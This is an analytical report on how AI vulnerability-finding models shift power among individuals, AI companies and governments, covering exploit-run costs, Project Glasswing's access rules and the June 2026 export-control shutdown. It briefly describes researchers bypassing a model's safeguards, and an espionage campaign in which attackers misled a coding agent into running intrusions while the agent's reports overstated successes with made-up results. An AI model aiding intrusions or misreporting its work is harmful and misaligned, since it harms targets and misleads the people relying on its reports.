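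Lower prices help defenders as well. Karpf claims that a start-up with ten employees can now test its software continuously, at a standard that used to require a $500,000-a-year contract with a specialist firm such as Trail of Bits. But Karpf also reports that on its best projects, Trail of Bits went from finding 15 bugs a week to 200. If a beginner goes from finding no flaws to finding one while a specialist firm goes from 15 to 200, more people can do the work but the gap between them widens. The levelling argument is stronger when it concerns a threshold, such as being able to break into a badly maintained network at all, because once someone can do that, it may matter little that others are far more capable.

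### Criminals and small states

People who make this argument accept that malicious people will benefit too. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) describes the "script kiddies" of the 1990s, who understood little about computers but attacked them with programs that others had written. AI widens this gap between what people understand and what they can do. Schneier worries about the character of the people who gain such abilities as much as their number. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do it, partly because their long training instils a professional ethic. Someone who acquires the ability without the training may never acquire the ethic.

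Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes one case in which well-known criminal groups worked together to plan a mass attack. They held a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second step of a login. Google worked with the vendor to fix the flaw and believes that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

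Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Their published evidence is mostly the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, lengthy explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. The criminals were also experienced, so the case has little bearing on what novices can do. It does suggest that criminal groups are catching up with states, which used to have far more zero-days.

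Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026) relays a Washington Post report on cyberattacks against at least nine major South Korean banks, allegedly by a 26-year-old living in southern China. The attacks exposed the financial data of tens of thousands of people. If the allegation is true, one person did what most people would have attributed to an organised group.

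North Korea is the clearest example of a smaller state using AI in this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them, which the analysts thought impractical to do by hand at that scale. North Korea was already experienced at hacking, however. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considered it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into systems. By November 2026, Arghire (2026) was reporting in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state and criminal groups were increasingly using teams of AI agents. Karpf expects small states to gain in defence too, because they could inspect their own critical infrastructure without a billion-dollar programme, but gives no example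 of a state that has done so.

Many of these attackers don't need an undiscovered flaw. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Newly capable attackers can most easily breach the systems Ptacek worries about, where a fix may exist but nobody has installed it.

### Is the spread welcome?

Karpf welcomes this shift and compares AI to the printing press, which ended the monasteries' control over who could read. A more recent precedent is PGP, the email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. The US government investigated him for distributing a munition, dropped the case in 1996 and had largely lifted its export controls on encryption by 2000. Criminals did use encryption, but it also made online shopping and private communication possible. Karpf concedes that attackers will adopt AI faster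 at first because they have no compliance departments. Ptacek argues that scarce attention kept the system stable. Karpf asks, "Stable for whom?", since the flaws were there all along and most software went unexamined because experts had better-paid work.

The reply is convincing for software that someone will repair. PGP is a weaker precedent, because encryption protects whoever uses it, whereas a tool that finds flaws protects nobody until users install a fix. A hospital with equipment that nobody updates did get some protection from attackers not knowing about the flaw.

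Schneier is gloomier but also doubts that restriction can work for long. He expects models that people run on their own machines to circulate without guardrails, and thinks monitoring the users of hosted models might gain "a few months at best". He considers the small open models just as good as the leading ones, but the July results for Kimi K3 only partly support this. Ptacek worries that legislators may respond to a wave of attacks with rules that burden defenders and don't affect attackers.

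### What a skill does not provide

The argument is weakest where it assumes that skill at finding flaws gives individuals power. Someone with that skill still needs access to the software. A bank's internal systems and most cloud services run on machines that outsiders can't copy, and probing them without permission is usually a crime. An honest researcher who does find a flaw then has to get the vendor to take a stranger's report seriously among a flood of others, many of them worthless.

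Supporters can answer that much valuable software is open source. Anyone can download Linux, Firefox or Ghost and search the code without asking permission, and a flaw in Linux affects companies whose own systems outsiders could not legally test. Ptacek also expects keeping source code secret to offer very little protection, since agents can work from the compiled version that customers receive. Carlini and colleagues examined closed-source programs offline under the terms of the vendors' bug bounty programmes, but without such terms, an individual may face a licence that forbids this. Neither answer applies to a service that runs only on its owner's servers.

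These obstacles also hinder honest researchers more than criminals. A criminal doesn't need legal permission or a vendor's good opinion, and can attack a live service that an honest researcher has to leave alone. So if models spread the skill equally, the criminal can use more of it. But criminals still need access to their targets. The groups that Google caught, for example, needed working passwords.

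Adkins and colleagues imagine a further shift, in which customers use agents to find and repair flaws in products they have bought instead of waiting for the vendor. That would give ordinary organisations a power that vendors have always held. They acknowledge that a home-made fix might be wrong or clash with the vendor's next update, and that nobody knows who would be liable.

Institutions can afford more searching than individuals, even when the software is free to download. Anthropic's several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a single 30-hour run. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run turned known Linux flaws into 948 working exploits. An individual can choose one add-on and get lucky, as Otto did, but cannot afford to search everything.

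## The case that power gathers in AI companies and large software firms

Several security researchers, internet-policy analysts and competition specialists point out that not everyone can use the same tools or see the same results, which makes unequal budgets matter more. An AI company that restricts its model decides who can use it to look for flaws, and its own searches reveal unfixed flaws in other companies' products. The first outsiders Anthropic gave access to included some of the world's largest software vendors. On this view, AI companies and big vendors gain power over everyone else even if all software becomes safer.

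### Choosing what to defend first

In April, Schneier and David Lie made the political version of the argument in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), objecting that Anthropic, a private company, was making "unilateral decisions" about which critical infrastructure to defend first. If Anthropic overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, the patients who suffer will have had no say. Schneier and Lie still think Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, and they call it sensible to let the vendors of popular software patch first.

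Schneier and Lie worry more about software that the fifty companies given access to the model don't understand. Models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably less well on medical devices or regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Most of the honest specialists who could do the same had no access, and Schneier and Lie doubt that fifty companies can replace a whole research community.

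They also complained that outsiders could not judge whether the restriction was justified, because Anthropic had published its successes without the model's false-alarm rate. Anthropic later released some of the missing data. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real.

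One company can also learn a lot about flaws in other people's software. In a letter that Rep. Latta's office published in May, lawmakers noted that more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on 7 April. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) describes how Anthropic combined jobs that the bug bounty market divides among separate parties. Anthropic searched for flaws, managed their disclosure and decided who else could use the model.

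The same analysis suggests why large vendors may gain when flaws become easy to find. The scarce skill is then telling whether a repair is right. In one set of tests, even the best AI agent wrote patches that passed every automated check but were wrong in about 20% of cases. Apple's engineers can tell whether a patch to macOS keeps the system working as intended, which outsiders usually can't. Easier discovery therefore makes the vendor's inside knowledge more valuable. The Internet Governance Project considers this a good reason to start with such firms.

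Competition scholar Madhavi Singh thinks Project Glasswing may break American antitrust law. Google could secure its browser with Mythos while it made competing browser makers wait, whose products might then be more vulnerable when the model became widely available. CrowdStrike gained a similar advantage over smaller security firms. Market analysts at ABI Research consider restricting access to the model practical but expect it to entrench existing advantages.

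Singh's economic argument is stronger than the legal one. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, so a case about a joint refusal to deal would need evidence that the partners agreed to exclude others. Singh doesn't provide any. As a modest remedy, Singh proposes that the partners ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement. The review could limit how long exclusivity lasts and check that members use the model only for security.

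Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, had to depend on someone else's access to Mythos to get curl's code scanned. Stenberg estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl has thirty billion installations. In a post quoted on bubbles.town, Stenberg describes signing a contract for access and then waiting for weeks, until someone else offered to run the scan. Anderegg (2026), in *On curl and Mythos*, stresses that the curl team never got to use the model directly. However, the scan found only one minor vulnerability, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. The delay seems to have done curl very little harm, so a restricted model may give its users only a small advantage on code that people have already searched thoroughly.

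### What a thousand flaws cost

On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the Linux kernel by an unreleased cybersecurity model. The company introduced GPT-6 Cyber the next day. OpenAI's agents looked for flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. They had to find the flaws as well as exploit them, although The Hacker News described the run as turning known flaws into exploits.

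Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents analysed 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines and wrote 1,169 working exploits. After accounting for overlaps, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws and had a draft patch for each. The whole run cost $1.21 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, a figure that Kovacs (2026) also gives in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

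Anthropic's attack on HAWK had a very different cost structure. HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is authentic. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher working with Mythos Preview found a way to halve its effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics.

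| Search | Result | Total cost of model use | Cost per result | Share of a result that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, July 2026 | 166 flaws | $513,690 | About $3,090 | About one third |
| Linux kernel, October 2026 | 948 flaws | $1.21 million | About $1,280 | Nearly four fifths |
| HAWK | One attack | About $100,000 | About $100,000 | 1% |

Between July and October, OpenAI's average cost to find a Linux flaw fell by nearly 60%, but its total bill more than doubled. It found almost six times as many flaws, partly because it used a stronger model.

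At October's average cost, an individual with $1,000 would expect to find 0.8 flaws, and a company with $1.21 million would expect to find 948. If the cost halved, the individual would expect 1.6 and the company about 1,900. The company would still find about 1,200 times as many, and its lead would double. A falling price narrows this gap only when the company starts to run out of flaws. There was little sign of that in Linux, where the October run found far more than the July run despite three months of fixes.

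Whoever holds a large collection of flaws can also learn things from it that they couldn't learn from a single flaw. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 of its exploits and identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted. It is withholding the details for security reasons, which is sensible but leaves OpenAI knowing more than independent researchers about how to attack Linux.

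The average cost makes finding a flaw look easier for a small buyer than it is, since someone who had stopped after spending $1,000 on HAWK would probably have had nothing to show for it. A large company can pay for ten such projects, accept that nine may fail, and pay people to check the results. Anthropic's researchers found an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES for a similar sum, and two of them then spent nearly a month checking it. HAWK therefore supports both sides of the debate, because the project needed less specialist knowledge than before but far more money than most individuals can spend.

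An individual with $1,000 has better prospects when one flaw is enough, as it is for a bug bounty hunter, who can earn money from a single valid report. Their prospects also depend on the size of the program. The thousand runs on OpenBSD in April cost up to $20 each, so $1,000 would have paid for about fifty. If only one run in the thousand could find the 27-year-old flaw, fifty runs chosen at random would have had about a 5% chance of including it. For a small website add-on, however, $1,000 might pay for several searches of the entire program, and a company that spent $1 million would gain little more. Someone who knows a neglected product well can also spend the money on searching its weakest part, if they can get a copy of the software and permission to use a suitable model.

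Large companies aren't the only ones able to find vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects either. When Anthropic sent curl a batch of reports in November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that someone else would probably have found the same problems, because many people now have capable models and tools.

### Who could share Glasswing's findings

According to Quartz, Project Glasswing also required partners to keep their findings inside the programme during its first weeks. This could give them an advantage even over organisations that used the same software. For example, a large hospital that learned of a flaw in its records system could switch off the affected feature before a fix existed, while a small clinic with the same system would not know about the flaw.

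Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to these terms in a May letter to Anthropic's chief executive, which appears in full in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. He asked Anthropic to let members warn trusted organisations, especially smaller ones that might never get Mythos or be able to afford it. He also urged OpenAI and other developers to allow such sharing.

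Anthropic has changed its rules to let Glasswing members disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms. Gottheimer's office presents this as a response to the letter. But Quartz reports that Anthropic had begun sending out the new terms the week before the letter, so the letter probably didn't cause the change. Other people had also been pressing for it.

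Anthropic said that the members had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attackers targeting them if their participation became known. The first worry is reasonable, since a careless warning about an unfixed flaw can help criminals. But it doesn't justify a general ban on warning anyone, because coordinated disclosure already lets people share such information privately.

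The advantage was also smaller than the original rule suggests. It lasted little more than a month, and Quartz had reported that information from banks with Mythos was reaching community and regional banks without it. Anthropic's new rule now lets members warn outsiders but doesn't require them to, so a vendor that finds a flaw in a component its competitor also uses can still choose not to tell the competitor. Outsiders therefore still depend on a member's goodwill or on the ordinary disclosure process.

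### Shared fixes, rival companies and free scans

Defenders of the AI companies reply that repairs to shared software protect everyone. By the end of the ten-day run and analysis, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws OpenAI found and were preparing patches for another 43, though developers acting independently did some of this work.

The reply is mainly about safety, though it also bears somewhat on power, because anyone secretly relying on a flaw loses that advantage once users install the fix. But OpenAI keeps its ability to search for more flaws, which most other people lack.

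Competition between AI companies is a better answer to the worry about concentrated power. If Anthropic turns down a security firm, the firm can apply to OpenAI or Google, so no single company has the final say. In June, OpenAI promised in *Daybreak* (2026) to "help democratize patching vulnerable software", and Google had admitted hundreds of partners by September. Each company has a commercial reason to serve customers that the others have neglected.

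So far, though, this competition has helped some firms that already had access to a restricted model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is initially offering GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as users. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing, and Mozilla had already fixed 271 Firefox flaws while testing Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. These firms now depend less on any one AI company, but their lead over firms without access to any restricted model may have grown. O'Shei accepts that restriction buys time but worries that independent maintainers will mostly have to deal with what other people's tools find.

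Both companies also help open-source projects directly. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, in which a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. The review is meant to avoid overwhelming small teams with reports (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic runs its OSS Scanner on its own machines and sends each project the results. Its first batch for curl contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs.

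A free scan improves safety but gives a project little control over the search. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model it uses or how often it repeats the scan. Curl's maintainers still had considerable control over how the findings were handled. They downgraded the one flaw that Anthropic had rated medium, published the reports as public issues so that anyone could help, and may leave the programme if future findings are equally minor. Usage credits do more to even out power when maintainers can spend them on searches they choose themselves.

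The Internet Governance Project expects exclusive clubs like Glasswing to become untenable once similar models are common. That would answer the objection that AI companies decide who may search for vulnerabilities, but a $1,000 budget would still buy less searching than a $1.2 million one. Schneier and Lie's proposal addresses both problems for at least some outsiders. They want independent audits, compulsory publication of how well the models perform, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. With that access, a university team that studies pacemakers could afford to examine one without waiting for its manufacturer to join a programme.

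## The case that governments which control AI companies gain most

An AI company that decides who may use its models to search for flaws still has to obey its own government. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two strongest models from foreigners, and Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that control over the best models has become a strategic asset for the countries where the companies that make them are based.

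The case starts from the claim that these models are becoming part of how a country defends its networks. A country whose defenders lack them when its attackers don't is in much the same position as a poorly funded hospital facing a modern criminal gang. Few countries can make their own. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models, and they produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. Other countries buy from suppliers that answer to a foreign government.

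Woodward and Rogoyski don't think the danger is acute yet, but they expect it to grow as the models improve.

### How one country can cut off the rest

The argument borrows an idea that Farrell and Newman (2019) developed to explain financial sanctions and internet surveillance. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. About 500 firms used it in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions did, and a bank without it would have struggled to do international business. Farrell and Newman call such a central intermediary a hub. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

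A government can use a hub to watch other states or cut them off only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could use the internet's hubs to watch other states but lacked the institutions to cut them off.

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the leading models, and the cloud services that run them, as a new hub, but the fit is imperfect. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital can switch to another company's model without persuading other hospitals to follow. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory for a similar reason. Customers remain dependent on a few AI companies because of the cost of competing with them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown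 about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. The chokepoint therefore depends on those companies' lead, and would weaken if equally good models were available elsewhere.

The history of satellite navigation suggests how countries that depend on foreign AI may react. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been allied with Washington for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that promises of access never fully reassure the countries that rely on them.

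Controls on encryption failed because people could copy the software and publish the ideas behind it. An open-weight model can also be copied, but a hosted model is more like GPS, since its owner runs it and can turn it off. A hosted model may be even harder to replace than GPS, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years, while a rival AI model would soon fall behind unless its builders kept spending.

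### The order of June 2026

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to share their strongest models with the government before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reports that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

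Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving Mythos or Fable to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

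Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled Fable and Mythos for every customer worldwide. Customers who used the two models through another firm's cloud platform also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Anthropic's other models kept working.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed Anthropic to resume giving Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. The listed organisations were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

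The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones. The American infrastructure firms therefore regained the strongest model before allied organisations did.

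The US government also gained influence over future models. Anthropic promised it earlier access to the models and their safeguards, computing power for official research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. Officials will see the company's reports on attackers before publication, and Anthropic will take part in a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. These promises resemble a mild form of the panopticon effect, because the US government may now learn who is misusing a model, and against whom, before other governments do.

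### Why the government acted

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's account, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In that account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The White House described the ban as "a last resort", according to the think tank CEPA. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, though Tech Policy Press attributes this to a single source.

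Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. The company argued that if the government treated every developer this way, new releases would essentially stop. In later tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in its own defence. But the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

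If a Chinese model could already do everything in Amazon's report, the order denied foreign attackers very little. The government's best reply is that nobody knew on 12 June how far the bypass might extend. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the full abilities of Mythos 5. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts investigated, but a poor one for a restriction by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

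### New powers on an uncertain legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

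Until June, US export controls on AI had almost always concerned chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Weights are easier to treat as an export than remote use, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, while a customer who types in a question never receives them. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

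Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close comparison with the rules for ordinary software. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but handing over the compiled version that a computer runs does not. A skilled person can still laboriously work backwards from the compiled version to something like the source. The Commerce Department could argue that a rival can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, but its own rules don't treat sharing compiled software as an export despite the same kind of risk. The order also covered every foreigner in the world, although the military intelligence rule applies to named countries.

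Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. The government would still have to explain why it had to block every answer, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. In a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress raised similar concerns about applying the 2018 law to AI models.

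Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Doubts about the order's legality had little effect, because Anthropic complied the evening it received the order, long before a court could have ruled. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the United States lacked the institutions to cut other countries off from the internet, but a letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to cut them off from AI models.

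### The allies' complaints

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, blamed overreliance on particular models and said "it is never a good idea to have one option". Newsday reports that at the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days later, President Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that also affected allies.

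The harm the shutdown did to anyone's security is hard to estimate. Axios describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" but names no attack that succeeded as a result. The older models still worked during the nineteen days without the newest ones, so the shutdown probably harmed businesses more through lost time than through break-ins. The same gap during a wave of attacks could be much more serious.

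June may also prove to be an exception, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case. But they expect governments that have shown a power works to use it again. Washington soon gave this view some support when it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The idea is not limited to one administration, since the Biden rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top.

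### Rival agencies in Washington

The US government did not act as a single body. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, traces the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to a July 2025 contract under which the company put its model Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon accepted limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then listed the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

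While that listing was in effect, the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department that both spies and defends, was already using Mythos Preview. CISA, the main civilian agency that helps the rest of the government and infrastructure operators defend their networks, did not get access until June.

The Commerce Department was similarly divided. Its testing centre worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards, and its secretary put the model under export controls. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable skills, so critics could see the order as a punishment for Anthropic. How the government uses its power to cut off a model may therefore depend on which officials have the most influence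 at the time, which foreign governments will find hard to plan for.

Allied bodies had less access to lose. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview and helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its release. British officials learned what the models could do, but that is less useful for defence than being able to search the systems of the country's own hospitals and power companies for flaws. NATO and ENISA had reportedly just joined Glasswing. If they moved to Mythos 5 with the other members on 9 June, they had it for three days.

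### Do governments depend on the companies instead?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also supports the opposite view, that governments now depend on private firms. The Pentagon could expel Anthropic but could not make it supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The government learned of the Fable bypass from Amazon's researchers and needed Anthropic's engineers to fix it.

Even a state with its own AI industry has relied on a foreign company's model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators gave the model a false purpose for the work and left an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical tasks to it. The model found and exploited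 flaws, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at only a few decision points. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model's reports overstated its successes and included some made-up results, so the operators had to check its work.

Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it and decided what to publish. Governments and outside analysts still know about it mostly from the company, and Woodward and Rogoyski caution that nobody has independently verified how successful it was. A company that runs a model for customers around the world can see attacks that an intelligence agency might miss.

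The campaign also exposes a weakness in the chokepoint. A ban by nationality is likely to restrict friendly governments more than hostile ones, because spies can open ordinary accounts under false names while an allied ministry has to apply under its own. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about this outcome, in which a country loses the best models for its own defence but still faces attackers who have something nearly as good.

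The evidence suggests that the US government is much better at denying a model to others than at getting what it wants from the model's maker. It took a commercial product off the world market in one evening, yet months of pressure did not win the Pentagon its contract. The balance may be shifting further towards the state, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted that the government must approve customers for their most advanced systems. A government without an AI company is weaker than both the US government and the company, because it needs the company to give it access and Washington not to object.

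### What other countries can do

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guaranteed access, much as they do for energy or weapons. They also want producer governments to publish the criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance and exempt them where possible. At Evian, Macron and other leaders discussed releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

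A contract with Anthropic would not have helped anyone on 12 June, because the company had to obey the order. A promise from Washington might have helped, but Lutnick kept the right to change even the list of approved American organisations. Allies have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Allies may still have to make large concessions to get a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a huge AI data centre.

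An open-weight model offers a different kind of protection, because a government that has stored a copy can keep running it whatever the US government decides. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a suitable national facility would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country with such a facility in June could have run a model without anyone's permission, though it would have had to use a weaker one. The stored copy is useless without the machines to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3.

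Future open-weight models may also be harder to get. Many of the best ones are Chinese. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) relays reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. In July, reports that the United States might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla and others to defend open models publicly. They argued that defenders need tools as capable as those attackers use. Neither government could recall copies that people had already downloaded, but those copies would gradually become outdated.

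Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the controls may eventually fail, but reply that a country denied access for months or years while the models are improving quickly suffers real harm.

Countries could also pool their computing power. After the June order, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU do this with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, Fortune (2026) reports. The EU already hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and to build four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each, but a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips and pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners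 are American. A data centre built to avoid American cloud services still leaves its owner dependent on the United States if it runs on American chips.

Pooling makes more sense for running models than for training the world's best. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. But better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can build a model about as good as last year's best. Such a model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which fixes to install first, but it may miss flaws that an attacker with this year's model can find.

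Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining these measures but warn countries not to neglect basic security. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more safety today than a pound spent training a model. Protecting infrastructure would make the country safer against most current attacks, but would give it no more say over who gets the next restricted model.

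## How far freely available models lag behind restricted ones

People disagree about whether restricting models gives vetted defenders a lasting advantage or only a few months' lead over users of open-weight models. In most measurements from 2026, open-weight models lag restricted ones by four to seven months, but the lag differs between skills, and it protects least against attackers who work from published fixes.

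### What the tests measure

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of short exercises that each require a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades these by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to ten years or more in the field. The second is a cyber range, a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a whole attack without help. Evaluators most often cite a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert about twenty hours to complete.

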